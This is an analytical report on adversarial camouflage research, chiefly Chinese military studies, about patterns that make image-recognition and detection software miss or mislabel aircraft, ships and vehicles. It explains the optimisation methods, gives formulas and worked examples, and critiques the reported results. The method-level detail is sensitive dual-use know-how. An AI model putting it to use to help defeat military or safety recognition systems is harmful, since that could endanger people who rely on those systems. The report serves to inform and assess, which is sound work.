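# Adversarial camouflage and the deception of enemy AI in Chinese military research

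## How AI reconnaissance recognises a target, and how a printed pattern can mislead it

Adversarial camouflage is paint or printed material that causes image-recognition software to miss an object or misidentify it. A computer calculates the pattern based on how a recognition model works, and the pattern covers much or all of the object's surface so that it works from many angles. An adversarial patch is a smaller version that covers one area and is easy to print and attach. Neither has to hide the object from people, so an aircraft under such a pattern may look garish to a human observer and still go undetected by a drone's software.

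Armed forces are interested in adversarial examples because software increasingly does the first search through drone and satellite pictures. In *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, Chen (2022) argues that these examples can delay or block an opponent who uses AI to speed up the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike on it. Chen works at the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, and the paper is part of a body of open Chinese research that exists alongside the older nets, paints and decoys of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

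### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 brightness values, which can run from 0 for black to 1 for white. A recognition model multiplies and adds these values through many layers to produce a few output numbers. Engineers train the model by running labelled pictures through it and adjusting its multipliers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels. They do not write in rules about wings or gun barrels, so the finished model may rely on features that a person would not pick out.

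A classifier assigns one label to a whole image. Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, used classifiers that give each ship image one confidence score for "civilian" and another for "military". The two scores add up to one, so a ship that scores 0.03 for civilian and 0.97 for military is labelled military. The 0.97 shows how strongly the model's calculation favours that label, not a measured probability that the label is correct, so a misled model can be wrong with a very high score.

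An object detector has to locate objects as well as classify them. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, divide its output into a box (four numbers), a confidence score and a category. The software then drops every box whose score falls below a threshold, which produces many false alarms if set too low and misses real targets if set too high. A printed pattern can therefore hide a bomber by lowering its score, even if the software would still classify it correctly. If the threshold is 0.4 and the pattern lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.3, the bomber disappears from the results.

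*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) describes how a human operator in a surveillance unit receives the software's detections and confirms or rejects each one. The operator therefore checks false alarms but not missed aircraft, which the software never forwards.

### Why a small change can flip the result

An adversarial example is an input altered by calculation to make a trained model give a wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that simple addition is enough to explain how such an input can exist.

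A very crude classifier could label the 100-by-100 picture by multiplying each pixel by a weight, adding up the products and outputting "military" if the total is above zero. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the total for a photograph of a frigate is 0.8. An attacker who knows the weights darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the total by only 0.0001, but all 10,000 changes lower it, so it falls by 1, to −0.2, and the output becomes "civilian". Hardly anyone would notice a change of one hundredth of the brightness scale. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.01.

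The general rule is that the shift equals the change per pixel times the sum of the sizes of all the weights. It grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel changes more. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the change per pixel that exactly reverses a total $w^{\top}x$:

$$\frac{2\,|w^{\top}x|}{\|w\|_1}$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For the frigate, the change is 2 × 0.8 / 100, or 0.016 per pixel, which moves the total from 0.8 to −0.8.

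Real networks compute more than a single sum, and the textbook calls the large number of inputs only a potential cause. *Adversarial example generation, defense, and application*, a Chinese review by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives a more general explanation. Training draws a boundary between classes that works for ordinary pictures but does not match the true boundary, and adversarial examples lie between the two. In both explanations, the attacker needs to know in which direction to change the picture, and ordinary dirt, shadow or noise will seldom change it that way.

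### Computing a pattern that survives a camera

Faint pixel changes of this sort are of little use on a battlefield. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues point out in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that standard adversarial examples often stop working after a slight change of angle or lighting. A military designer also cannot change the background, such as the sky behind an aircraft. The pattern has to go on the object's own surface, but it can use strong, visible colours.

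The remedy for changing angles is to build them into the calculation. In its general form the problem reads:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\ t \sim T}\left[\,J\big(f(A(p,x,t)),\,y\big)\,\right]$$

$p$ is the pattern, a grid of colours. $X$ is a collection of photographs of the object and $x$ is one of them. $T$ is a range of conditions (viewpoint, distance, light, camera noise) and $t$ is one random draw from it. $A$ is the operation that lays the pattern on the object in the photograph under those conditions. The model $f$ processes the altered picture, $y$ is the correct label, and $J$ measures the error, which is large when the model gives the correct label little confidence. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the draws. "Arg max" selects the pattern with the highest average error, and $\hat{p}$ is that pattern.

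Suppose a designer tests two patterns for a military truck on one photograph under three conditions and chooses the one with the higher average error. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the model's confidence in "military truck". Pattern A cuts the confidence to 0.05 from directly above but leaves it at 0.90 from the side and at dusk. Its errors are 3.00, 0.11 and 0.11, with an average of 1.07. Pattern B cuts the confidence to 0.30 in all three conditions, for an average error of 1.20, so the designer chooses B even though A produced the largest single error. However, a high average does not guarantee that a pattern works in every condition. If A had cut the confidence to 0.01 from above, its average would have been 1.61 and the designer would have chosen it, although the model would still have recognised the truck with 0.90 confidence in the other two conditions.

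The computer starts from a random pattern, lays it on a batch of photographs, and works out for each coloured dot whether a little more or less red, green or blue would raise the recognition model's error. It then adjusts all the dots and repeats, while the model's weights stay fixed. Athalye and colleagues named the averaging method Expectation Over Transformation, and it has become a standard tool. Wang and colleagues list commonly used ranges, including rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, contrast from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, and scaling from 0.25 to 1.25. These ranges are guesses about the conditions of use, so a pattern computed for rotations of up to 15 degrees may not work at 40.

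The calculation usually includes two further terms because the pattern has to be physically produced. A non-printability score penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and a total-variation term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring dots, which a camera at a distance would blur away.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle with a surface pattern computed to make a classifier label it "rifle". In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. The method worked less well on a baseball designed to be labelled "espresso", which got that label in 59 photographs, another wrong label in 31 and the correct one in 10. They also found that a pattern generally has to change the surface more strongly to work across a wider range of conditions. This is a drawback for a vehicle, which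 a drone may photograph from any side, because a stronger change tends to make the vehicle more conspicuous.

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues computed a conspicuous sticker and put it on a table next to a banana. The classifier's label changed from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99%. The sticker did not need to cover the banana, and the researchers could design it without knowing what else would be in the picture.

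### How the studies differ

The published studies use the same mathematics for rather different tasks, and a success rate means little without knowing which task it belongs to.

One difference between patterns is how much of the object they cover. A patch is cheap and quick to attach, but Wang and colleagues note that it works only from certain views, and that a design computed as a flat picture fits badly on a curved surface. Whole-surface camouflage wraps round the object. The designer needs a three-dimensional model of the vehicle and rendering software to show how the paint would look from each side, and must then paint the design onto a real vehicle.

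Knowledge of the enemy's model matters more. In a white-box attack, the designer has the model's structure and weights and can calculate which way to adjust each part of the pattern. In a black-box attack, the designer lacks this access, and Zhang and colleagues describe two ways round the problem. One is to send the model many test pictures and study its outputs, which an army will seldom be able to do with an opponent's reconnaissance software. The other is to compute the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. Brown and colleagues found that a patch had to be much larger to work reliably on a model that they hadn't used to compute it. Their printed sticker had some effect on another developer's phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the image.

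A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong label, such as "civilian ship", which is harder than an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do. Wang and colleagues also count patches that hide an object from a detector as untargeted. The consequences differ too, because a warship mistaken for a ferry is still detected, and the deception may put real ferries at risk.

Finally, tests differ in whether anyone physically made the pattern. In a digital test the researcher pastes it into image files, while in a physical test somebody prints or paints it and photographs the result, so ink, glare, folds and shadows affect the image. Physical tests also vary in realism. Wang and colleagues complain that work on vehicle camouflage has generally relied on small model cars, which they consider far from a realistic attack.

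### Norwegian frigates and Dutch aerial images

Military use of such patterns began outside China. In *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels*, Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell military ships from civilian ones. They then used a second network, a generator, to produce patterns that would make the first one fail when laid over parts of a ship. The group, whose work was connected with the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reported that the patterns were very effective against the original classifier in a digital, white-box test. They called the patterns adversarial camouflage, though most would be patches in this report's terms.

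In the follow-up by Løkken and colleagues, the military-civilian classifiers were trained on 93,000 pictures from a website for ship enthusiasts. For the pattern generator, the group took 500 pictures of frigates and marked by hand the area of each hull or superstructure that the generator could alter. As a check, they filled the same areas with a checkerboard or pieces of cruise-ship photographs. The classifiers still labelled the frigates as military with confidence, so the computed pattern's effect did not come simply from making the surface look odd.

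The group also trained a generator against four classifiers at once, aiming more modestly to push confidence in "military" below 25%, and reported that this weakened a wider range of models. However, all four classifiers came from a single family of networks, so the result is weak evidence of transfer to an unrelated design. *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, a companion study by Løkken, Brattli and colleagues, found that the patterns became less effective as the researchers degraded them.

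Adhikari and colleagues, who cite the Norwegian work as the earlier military example, moved the idea from ships to aircraft on the ground. Most of them worked at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, and two at the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They attacked a version of YOLOv2, a widely used object detector, that others had trained on aerial pictures. Their images came from DOTA, a public collection of about 2,800 large pictures from Google Earth and satellites, which they cut into tiles. They used 2,200 tiles with aircraft to compute the patches and 850 to test them. An aircraft seen from above can point in any direction, so they rotated the patch through a full circle while computing it, and the finished patterns were mostly rings.

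Any object laid on an aircraft hides part of it, so the Dutch group tested every arrangement twice, once with the computed patch and once with a patch of random coloured noise. They measured average precision, which combines the share of aircraft found with the share of false alarms over all thresholds. They treated the detector's results on the untouched pictures as correct, so a score of 100% means the patch changed nothing.

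| Arrangement | Patch width and height, relative to the box round the aircraft | Average precision with noise patch | Average precision with computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch on the aircraft | 0.2 × 0.2 | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small patch on the aircraft | 0.1 × 0.1 | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large patch beside the aircraft | 0.2 × 0.2 | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch hid every aircraft when the detector was set so that one detection in five was a false alarm, but the noise patch shows that about half of this effect came from covering part of the image. The small patch is better evidence that the pattern itself works. It took up only 1% of the box, and noise of that size did almost nothing, yet the calculated pattern cut the score by more than half. A less colourful version was much weaker, and two smaller patches did no better than one.

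The test was digital and white-box, with a single detector. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to behave similarly, but left testing one, and testing other detectors, to later work. RAND, the US research organisation, considers such hiding attacks less of a risk to American forces than academic papers imply. The Dutch study nevertheless attracted attention quickly. IQT's *The promises and perils of adversarial camouflage* singled it out as the most relevant earlier paper, and Wang and colleagues in China cite it in their survey.

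### Who publishes in China, and what an affiliation proves

The survey's authorship is a fair sample of the institutions involved. Wang's co-authors work at two PLA institutions, the Defense Innovation Institute of the Academy of Military Science and the National University of Defense Technology. Wang lists both the Defense Innovation Institute and Zhejiang University, which is civilian. Chen's employer is one of the state aerospace and aviation institutes, which also work in this field. Civilian universities do too, and some have defence ties through joint appointments, shared projects or laboratories. The review by Zhang and colleagues involved several universities and a state key laboratory in Zhengzhou, and received money from national research programmes. The applications it covers are hidden messages and digital watermarks. Adversarial examples are an ordinary topic in computer science,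 and much Chinese work on them has nothing to do with vehicles.

An author's PLA affiliation makes a military interest more likely and shows that the subject was not too sensitive to publish. It does not show whether a commander asked for the study, whether anyone has painted a vehicle with the result, or whether the researchers had attack or defence in mind. In a single abstract, Wang and colleagues call it urgent to make recognition systems more robust, that is, better at giving right answers under disturbance, and also offer their survey as help in "developing stronger physical adversarial attacks". The Dutch researchers likewise published a patch for hiding aircraft while they were building a tool to help operators spot such patches.

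A paper's content is usually better evidence than the address at the top. The relevant details are which objects the researchers chose, what viewing height and sensor they assumed, and whether they printed the pattern or left it as an image file.

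## A rocket academy's patch that makes military targets read as civilian cars (2025)

The China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, a state institute in Beijing, develops the Long March rockets. In *Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method* (2025), Yang, Li and three colleagues at its R&D centre describe a patch designed to make image-recognition software label aircraft, warships and armoured vehicles as civilian cars. They argue that AI reconnaissance from unmanned systems is now mature and widely used, and that ways to mislead it are urgently needed. They present the patch as protection for high-value targets.

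The article appeared in the journal *Missiles and Space Vehicles* in August 2025, nine months after Yang and colleagues submitted it. Four of the five researchers list AI security and confrontation among their research fields, which suggests that the academy has a regular group working on the subject. They cite the Norwegian frigate study and the Dutch aircraft study as military precedents, and write that most existing patches work on one kind of object but lose their effect on others.

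In the article, "deception" (欺骗) means making the software give any wrong label, and "camouflage" (伪装) means making it give the label "civilian car". These are the untargeted and targeted versions of the same attack.

### How they compute the pattern

Yang and colleagues built two classifiers on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two standard networks that are about ten years old. They kept the layers that process the image and added new final layers for their own categories. They computed patches on one network at a time with full access to it, which makes the attack white-box. This needed only a single 2080 Ti, a graphics card sold for gaming.

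The computer improves a random patch step by step, as in the earlier studies. Each step uses the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction and strength with which a small change would alter the loss. The loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{ori}}$$

The attraction term, $L_{\text{target}}$, rewards a higher score for "civilian car", and the repulsion term, $L_{\text{ori}}$, rewards a lower score for the true class. With $\alpha$ set to 0.25, the attraction term has four times the weight of the repulsion term.

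The update rule turns the gradient $G_t$ at step $t$ into a new patch $p_t$:

$$G^{\text{key}}_t = \frac{G_t}{\max(G_t)}, \qquad G'_t = \varepsilon\, G_t + \frac{G_t}{\lVert G_t \rVert}, \qquad p_t = p_{t-1} - \delta\, G^{\text{key}}_t + \eta\, G'_t$$

The key-region term, $G^{\text{key}}_t$, is the gradient divided by its largest value, so the most sensitive pixel gets a 1. The momentum term, $G'_t$, combines the gradient with the gradient divided by its overall size. The published weights are $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 20$ and $\eta = 1$.

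Suppose a picture has only three pixels, with gradients of 0.8, −0.4 and 0.1. The largest gradient is 0.8, and the overall size, or Euclidean length, of all three is 0.9.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Contribution of the key-region term | −20.0 | +10.0 | −2.5 |
| Contribution of the momentum term | +1.3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Change to the patch | −18.7 | +9.4 | −2.3 |

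The key-region term is about 15 times as large as the momentum term at every pixel. It would still be larger at every pixel if one measured the overall size by the sum of the absolute values, or replaced that part of the momentum term with plus or minus one. The momentum term also has the wrong sign, because the rule subtracts one multiple of the gradient and adds another. The imbalance would normally be greater in a picture with tens of thousands of pixels, because each pixel would make up a much smaller part of the overall size.

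Neither name describes its term very well. The key-region term scales the gradient so that the most sensitive pixel moves by 20 brightness levels and the others move in proportion, but it doesn't mark out a region. Momentum in such attacks usually means carrying over part of the gradients from earlier steps to keep the direction steady, but the formula uses only the current gradient. With these weights, the rule comes close to ordinary gradient descent with large steps. Yang and colleagues limit the patch to changes of 60 levels up or down, evidently on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A pixel that moves by 18.7 levels a step in the same direction reaches that limit on the fourth step.

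The last operation cuts the patch to shape and puts it on the picture:

$$X_{\text{adv}} = M \odot p + X_{\text{ori}}$$

$X_{\text{ori}}$ is the original picture, and $M$ is a mask, a grid with ones inside the chosen shape and zeros outside. $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In the main experiments the shape is a circle with a random position and rotation. If the three pixels above have brightness 100, 120 and 90, and the circle covers only the first two, their brightness in the altered picture is 81, 129 and 90.

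The pattern is added to the picture's colours, so the original picture still shows through. A printed sticker would replace the colours underneath. To reproduce the effect on a real tank, someone would have to paint the sum of the pattern and the tank's colours as they appear in one particular photograph, and do the same to the ground wherever the circle extends past the tank. The calculation also varies only position and rotation. It doesn't account for changes in light, distance and viewing angle, or for which colours a printer can reproduce. Yang and colleagues tested the patches only in image files, and the patches are far from anything a unit could attach to a vehicle.

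The description does not specify whether one pattern was used for all pictures or each picture got its own. The difference matters because a defender cannot compute a pattern for a reconnaissance photograph that the enemy has not yet taken.

### Pictures from a military algorithm contest

Most of the pictures came from "Huiyan Action" (慧眼行动), a national challenge for intelligent algorithms in confrontation. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society, organised the contest. Its dataset has 26,200 training pictures and 1,200 test pictures in 20 classes. Yang and colleagues name seven of these classes, most of them military: helicopters, airliners, early-warning aircraft, transport aircraft, amphibious assault ships, main battle tanks and howitzers.

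CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists a "National Intelligent Algorithm Confrontation Challenge" in a survey of PLA technology contests. The contest aimed to promote research, select the best algorithms and teams, and build an open-source platform for attack and defence between military AI systems. It is probably the Huiyan contest, whose full title matches, but CSET's entry does not mention "Huiyan" or the organisers. Neither CSET nor Yang and colleagues say what entrants had to do. The labelled pictures suggest target recognition, and the word "confrontation" suggests that some entrants attacked what others had built.

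Such a contest would not be unusual, since five of the 14 challenges that CSET found in PLA notices from 2023 and 2024 refer explicitly to attack and defence with drones or AI. The rocket academy got a large set of labelled military targets without having to collect it itself.

The civilian cars came from Stanford Cars, a public image collection used to train software to recognize makes and models. Yang and colleagues randomly picked 1,450 of its pictures for training and 169 for testing. Most show a single car at close range, photographed from about the height of a person. A classifier trained on these pictures alongside the military ones may therefore separate cars from military targets partly by the style of the photograph. A drone's software would have to learn what cars look like from the air, and a pattern that imitates a close-up taken from the ground might not fool it.

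To make the classifier more resistant, Yang and colleagues also added 1,200 correctly labelled pictures with patches to the training data. This technique, adversarial training, serves defence as much as attack. The added pictures made up only about 4% of the training set, and a newly computed patch still defeated the classifier. The test may also be flawed, because the number of added pictures equals the number of test pictures in the contest set. The article does not make clear whether Yang and colleagues made the added pictures from those test pictures. If they did, the classifier was trained on altered copies of the pictures later used to test it.

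### Six per cent accuracy, and how many cars

The classifier labelled 95.7% of the pictures correctly before the attack and 6.0% after it. Yang and colleagues report a success rate of 38.2% for the label "civilian car". They subtracted 57.5%, the share of pictures that did not get that label, from the original accuracy of 95.7%. This makes little sense because the two figures measure different things. By their own definition, the success rate is 100% minus 57.5%, or 42.5%, so the article understates its main result.

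The other 51.5% of the pictures got some other wrong label, which could be any of the remaining contest classes, so a howitzer might be labelled a main battle tank and still be a target. Even the label "civilian car" would help some objects much more than others. It could plausibly protect a tank on a road, but an amphibious assault ship is more than 200 metres long and is in water, so any system that has the scale of its pictures could reject the label at once.

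These results needed a very large patch. At the full strength of 60 levels, a patch covering a tenth of the picture caused 0.2% of the targets to be classified as cars. The share rose to 6.2% when the patch covered three tenths, 19.7% at four tenths, 35.9% at half and 42.5% at six tenths. With six tenths covered, reducing the strength to 30 levels lowered the share to 9.5%, and at 10 levels no targets were classified as cars. Yang and colleagues conclude that the patch has to be both large and strong.

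A circle that covers 60% of a square picture has a diameter 87% as long as the picture's side. If the circle stays inside the frame, it can hardly move, so placing it at random makes little difference, and it covers the target and much of the background wherever it lies. By comparison, the Dutch patch that cut detection of aircraft by more than half took up 1% of the box around the aircraft.

### The model under attack was also one of the judges

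Yang and colleagues scored every patch with a "joint classifier" made up of both networks. One of the two was always the network they had used to compute the patch, so a white-box success could look like a more general one.

The paper does not explain how the two networks were combined, but the joint accuracy looks like a simple average of their separate accuracies. A faint patch computed on the VGG network, with changes of at most 10 levels over a tenth of the picture, cut the joint accuracy from 95.7% to 48.1%, almost exactly half. Making the patch six times as large lowered the joint accuracy only slightly further, to 47.3%. An average would give this result if the VGG network failed on nearly every picture while ResNet stayed as accurate as before. A patch of the same size and strength as the first, computed on ResNet, left the joint accuracy at 93.4%.

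If that reading is right, the faint patches did not transfer at all, but the strongest one did, though only between two networks trained on the same pictures. A joint accuracy of 6.0% means that ResNet was right on at most 12% of the pictures, although the patch came from the other network. The evidence that the label "civilian car" transferred is weaker, because a joint share of 42.5% could come from the VGG network alone, if it gave that label to 85% of the pictures and ResNet gave it to none. Separate figures for each network would resolve this, but Yang and colleagues do not give them.

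### The rival method and the variants

Yang and colleagues compared their method with GDPA, an earlier method from Georgia State University. In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, Li and Ji (2021) trained a separate network that generates a patch pattern and its position for each picture in a single pass. They reasoned that classifiers rely on different regions in different pictures, so a patch in a fixed or random place is less effective.

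Yang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of their method to see what each contributed. The table shows the outcomes as shares of the test pictures, calculated from their reported accuracies.

| Patch | Still correct | Labelled "civilian car" | Other wrong label | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, computed on VGG | 6.0% | 42.5% | 51.5% | 0.701 |
| Full method, computed on ResNet | 27.3% | 28.9% | 43.8% | 0.615 |
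| GDPA | 22.9% | 11.6% | 65.5% | 0.625 |
| VGG, without the attraction term | 7.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.558 |
| VGG, without the repulsion term | 8.1% | 39.8% | 52.1% | 0.696 |
| VGG, with an ordinary momentum method | 8.9% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 0.556 |
| VGG, split into four circles | 12.4% | 24.3% | 63.3% | 0.635 |

GDPA does much worse here than in its inventors' own tests. Li and Ji reported that patches covering 1% of the pixels forced the chosen wrong label in 89.3% of cases on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday pictures, and that patches covering 10% did so in 99.9%. Their lowest figure at 10% was 92.8%, for traffic signs. They tested the patches on the same model they had attacked, and their method can completely replace the pixels underneath. Yang and colleagues say they used the same parameters for GDPA as for their own patch, which would mean a patch so large that choosing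 a good position for it brings almost no advantage. GDPA also distorted the pictures less, at 0.194 against 0.282. The comparison probably tested GDPA under conditions that do not suit it, so it is poor evidence that the new method is better in general.

Without the attraction term, the patch distorted the pictures even more than the full method did and lowered the classifier's accuracy almost as much, but no target was classified as a car. The 42.5% share of cars must therefore come from that term, which pulls the classification towards "car". Mere disturbance of the picture might still explain the fall in accuracy to 6.0%, because Yang and colleagues, unlike the Dutch group, did not test a patch of random noise with the same size and strength. The repulsion term adds little, since removing it lowers the share of cars by less than three percentage points.

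The ordinary momentum method also failed to get any picture classified as a car, and Yang and colleagues take this as proof that their update rule is what makes the chosen label possible. One comparison is weak evidence for that. The ordinary method may have failed because its step size was unsuitable, and they report no attempt to tune it.

The overall index makes the differences look more orderly than they are. It gives half its weight to the attack's success and half to how little the picture changes:

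$$\text{Ave} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(1-\beta)(1-A_a) + \beta(1-A_t) + (1-D)\Big], \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

$A_a$ is the accuracy after the attack, $A_t$ is the share of pictures that do not get the label "civilian car", and $D$ is the distortion, the size of the change relative to the size of the original picture. A patch that changed nothing would score 0.51. Many of the weaker patches computed on ResNet score below that, and the faintest VGG patch, which never produced the label "civilian car", scores 0.617, almost the same as GDPA. The index means little to a commander who wants to hide a vehicle, because reconnaissance software does not compare the picture with an unpainted original.

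The split-patch test is the most relevant to practical use, because real equipment seldom offers one large unbroken surface. When Yang and colleagues replaced the large circle with four smaller ones of the same total area and strength, the share of targets classified as cars fell from 42.5% to 24.3%. Wheels, hatches, rotor blades and gun barrels would divide a pattern much more than this.

### The ship detector

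In the last experiment, Yang and colleagues tested the patches on an object detector instead of classifiers. They ran YOLOv5, a later member of the detector family used in the Dutch study, on HRSC2016, a public collection of high-resolution satellite images of ships. The patches covered less than 2% of the box around each ship. The detector reported a ship only when its confidence reached 0.7.

| Measure | Before | After |
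|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of detections that are correct | 52.2% | 26.9% |
| Recall: share of ships found | 33.7% | 16.2% |
| Mean average precision, boxes overlapping by at least half (mAP@0.5) | 0.397 | 0.168 |
| Mean average precision over stricter overlaps (mAP@0.5:0.95) | 0.297 | 0.115 |

A very small patch halved the share of ships that the detector found, which at first sight makes this the most useful result in the article. The patch only had to push scores below the detector's threshold, which is easier than making the detector label a target "civilian car".

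But the detector was poor even without the patches, finding only 337 of 1,000 ships. The patches hid 175 of those. The strict threshold explains some of the missed ships, but it should also have left mostly correct detections, and almost half were wrong. A well-trained detector would score many ships far above the threshold, and lowering those scores enough to hide the ships might take a much larger patch.

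False alarms also rose, from about 310 per 1,000 ships before the attack to about 440 after it, based on the published precision and recall. An operator who checks each detection by hand would have slightly fewer to check, but almost three in four would be false, up from just under half.

Yang and colleagues do not say whether they computed these patches on YOLOv5 itself or reused the ones computed on the classifiers. If they computed them on YOLOv5, this is another white-box test. Successful transfer from the classifiers, which are a different kind of model, would be a striking result that they would probably have pointed out.

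## Whole-vehicle camouflage from PLA army and military science institutes

A patch stuck on a car door works best when the camera faces it squarely. From 60 degrees to one side it looks half as wide, from 80 degrees about a sixth as wide, and from the other side of the car the camera cannot see it. A designer who computes the patch on flat pictures can move, turn and resize it, but these changes don't narrow the pattern in one direction as perspective does. The rocket academy's patch has this weakness because Yang and colleagues varied only its position and rotation.

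Researchers at two PLA army universities and the Academy of Military Science instead compute patterns for the whole surface of a three-dimensional vehicle model. In three of their studies, published between 2021 and 2024, the only physical test used a toy or a 3D-printed model.

### Painting a computer model from every side

*Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflages for Image Classifiers* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Adv-Camou. Duan Yexin lectures at the Army Military Transportation University in Zhenjiang, and the corresponding author, Pan Zhisong, is a professor at the Army Engineering University in Nanjing. The article appeared in *Acta Electronica Sinica* in March 2024, 16 months after it was submitted.

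The method starts from a computer model of a jeep. A mesh of small flat faces gives the jeep its shape, and a texture, which is an ordinary flat picture, covers the mesh like wrapping paper. A renderer, the kind of software that draws the scenes in video games, then calculates how the jeep would look to a camera in any position. In symbols:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = R\big((m, c_{\text{adv}}), e\big), \qquad \hat{c} = \arg\min_{c_{\text{adv}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{e \sim E}\big[J(l(x_{\text{adv}}), y^{*})\big]$$

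The renderer $R$ produces a picture $x_{\text{adv}}$ of the mesh $m$ with texture $c_{\text{adv}}$, under conditions $e$ drawn at random from a range $E$. The recognition model turns this picture into raw scores $l$. The error $J$ is small when the model gives high confidence to $y^{*}$, the wrong label the designer wants. As in the method of Athalye and colleagues, the computer searches for the texture $\hat{c}$ with the lowest average error.

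In every round, the computer renders the jeep under new conditions, scores the pictures and works back from the error to adjust the texture. This works because the calculation links each pixel of a picture to the texture dots that produced it. Suppose a dot is on the left door and a batch contains three views. Making the dot slightly redder would lower the error by 0.03 in the view from the left and raise it by 0.01 in the view from the front left. It would have no effect in the view from the right, where the dot is out of sight. On average, more red lowers the error by about 0.007, so the computer adds red.

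The jeep can face any direction in these pictures. Brightness varies from half to twice the normal level, and small random shifts in colour imitate printing errors. The backgrounds are plain colours. The greatest camera distance is less than three times the smallest, a narrow range for a vehicle that a drone might photograph from anywhere.

Duan and colleagues computed the texture on four classifiers at once, because a pattern that misleads several networks is more likely to mislead an unfamiliar one. They aimed for the labels "tractor" and "traffic light". The classifiers were trained on ImageNet, an image collection with so many categories of car that a classifier easily confuses one with another, and rendered images may also cause mistakes. These mistakes would rarely lead a classifier to label a jeep a traffic light, so a targeted attack gives clearer evidence that the texture caused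 the error.

They put no limit on how garish the texture could become, reasoning that people recognise a vehicle mainly by its shape, and left a more natural appearance to later work. The 2022 paper *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* describes a compromise in which the computer first matches the whole texture to the background to fool people, then alters selected areas to fool the detector.

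### The jeep in a simulated street

For the test, Duan and colleagues simulated a city street in the game engine Unity. They placed the camera at random points around and above the jeep and rendered 120 bright and 120 dim pictures for each texture. Simulation allows every pattern to be tested under comparable conditions, which is hard to do outdoors. The classifiers recognised the jeep in every picture when it had its original paint.

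The rival textures were patches on the roof, bonnet and sides. Some came from the method of Brown and colleagues, and others from RP2, which its inventors had tried on stop signs. As a control, the group covered the jeep with pictures of real tractors or traffic lights. The table gives the share of pictures that received the intended label, averaged here over the three classifiers not used to compute Adv-Camou.

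| Texture | "Tractor", bright | "Tractor", dim | "Traffic light", bright | "Traffic light", dim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Camou, whole body | 69.2% | 41.1% | 19.2% | 34.7% |
| Patches, method of Brown and colleagues | 33.9% | 10.6% | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| Patches, RP2 | 27.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Pictures of the real object | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The abstract gives the gain over patches as "more than 25%", meaning percentage points. With one of the four source classifiers included, Adv-Camou's average success rate is 44.9%, more than double the 19.1% of the best patches. Some of this gain may come from covering more of the jeep, since the patches left gaps between them.

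The article also claims that Adv-Camou outperforms DAS. The tractor texture does, averaging 61.9% against 47.1% for DAS, but the two Adv-Camou textures together do not, although DAS had the easier task because it is an untargeted method.

The label "tractor" worked better than "traffic light", probably because a jeep's wheels, which kept their normal appearance, also suit a tractor. Results for shipping containers and barrels, which have no wheels, support this explanation: against the three unfamiliar classifiers, a traffic-light texture succeeded on about 52% of the container pictures and 55% of the barrel pictures, compared with 27% for the jeep. The parts of a vehicle that have to stay unpainted therefore limit which false identities a designer can give it.

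### Clarifai and the printed jeep

Duan and colleagues also submitted 100 simulated pictures of the tractor-textured jeep to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, which labelled 42 of them "tractor" with a high score. They had no access to Clarifai's model, and its categories differ from ImageNet's, so this is better evidence of transfer than a test on another academic classifier. However, the pictures were rendered, and "tractor" was the easier of the two labels. Clarifai's scores do not add up to one, so a picture can score high for several labels at once. Duan and colleagues do not report whether the pictures also scored high for "car" or "vehicle", or how often Clarifai labelled pictures of the ordinary jeep "tractor".

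For the physical test, the group 3D-printed a jeep with the tractor texture, put it on a turntable and filmed it with a phone. Across five videos, the classifier labelled 1,410 of 2,122 frames (66%) "tractor", ranging from 58% to 72%. The texture worked better in brighter light, perhaps because the camera lost detail in the dark.

This classifier, Inception-v3, was one of the four that the group had used to compute the texture, so the 66% comes from a white-box test and doesn't measure transfer to other classifiers. Neighbouring frames of a turntable video are almost identical, so the 2,122 frames amount to far fewer independent trials. The result does show that the colours survived printing and filming.

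The article's stated aims are to make recognition systems more secure and to protect privacy, and it discusses vehicles in the context of self-driving cars. A reconnaissance system would also have to find the jeep before labelling it.

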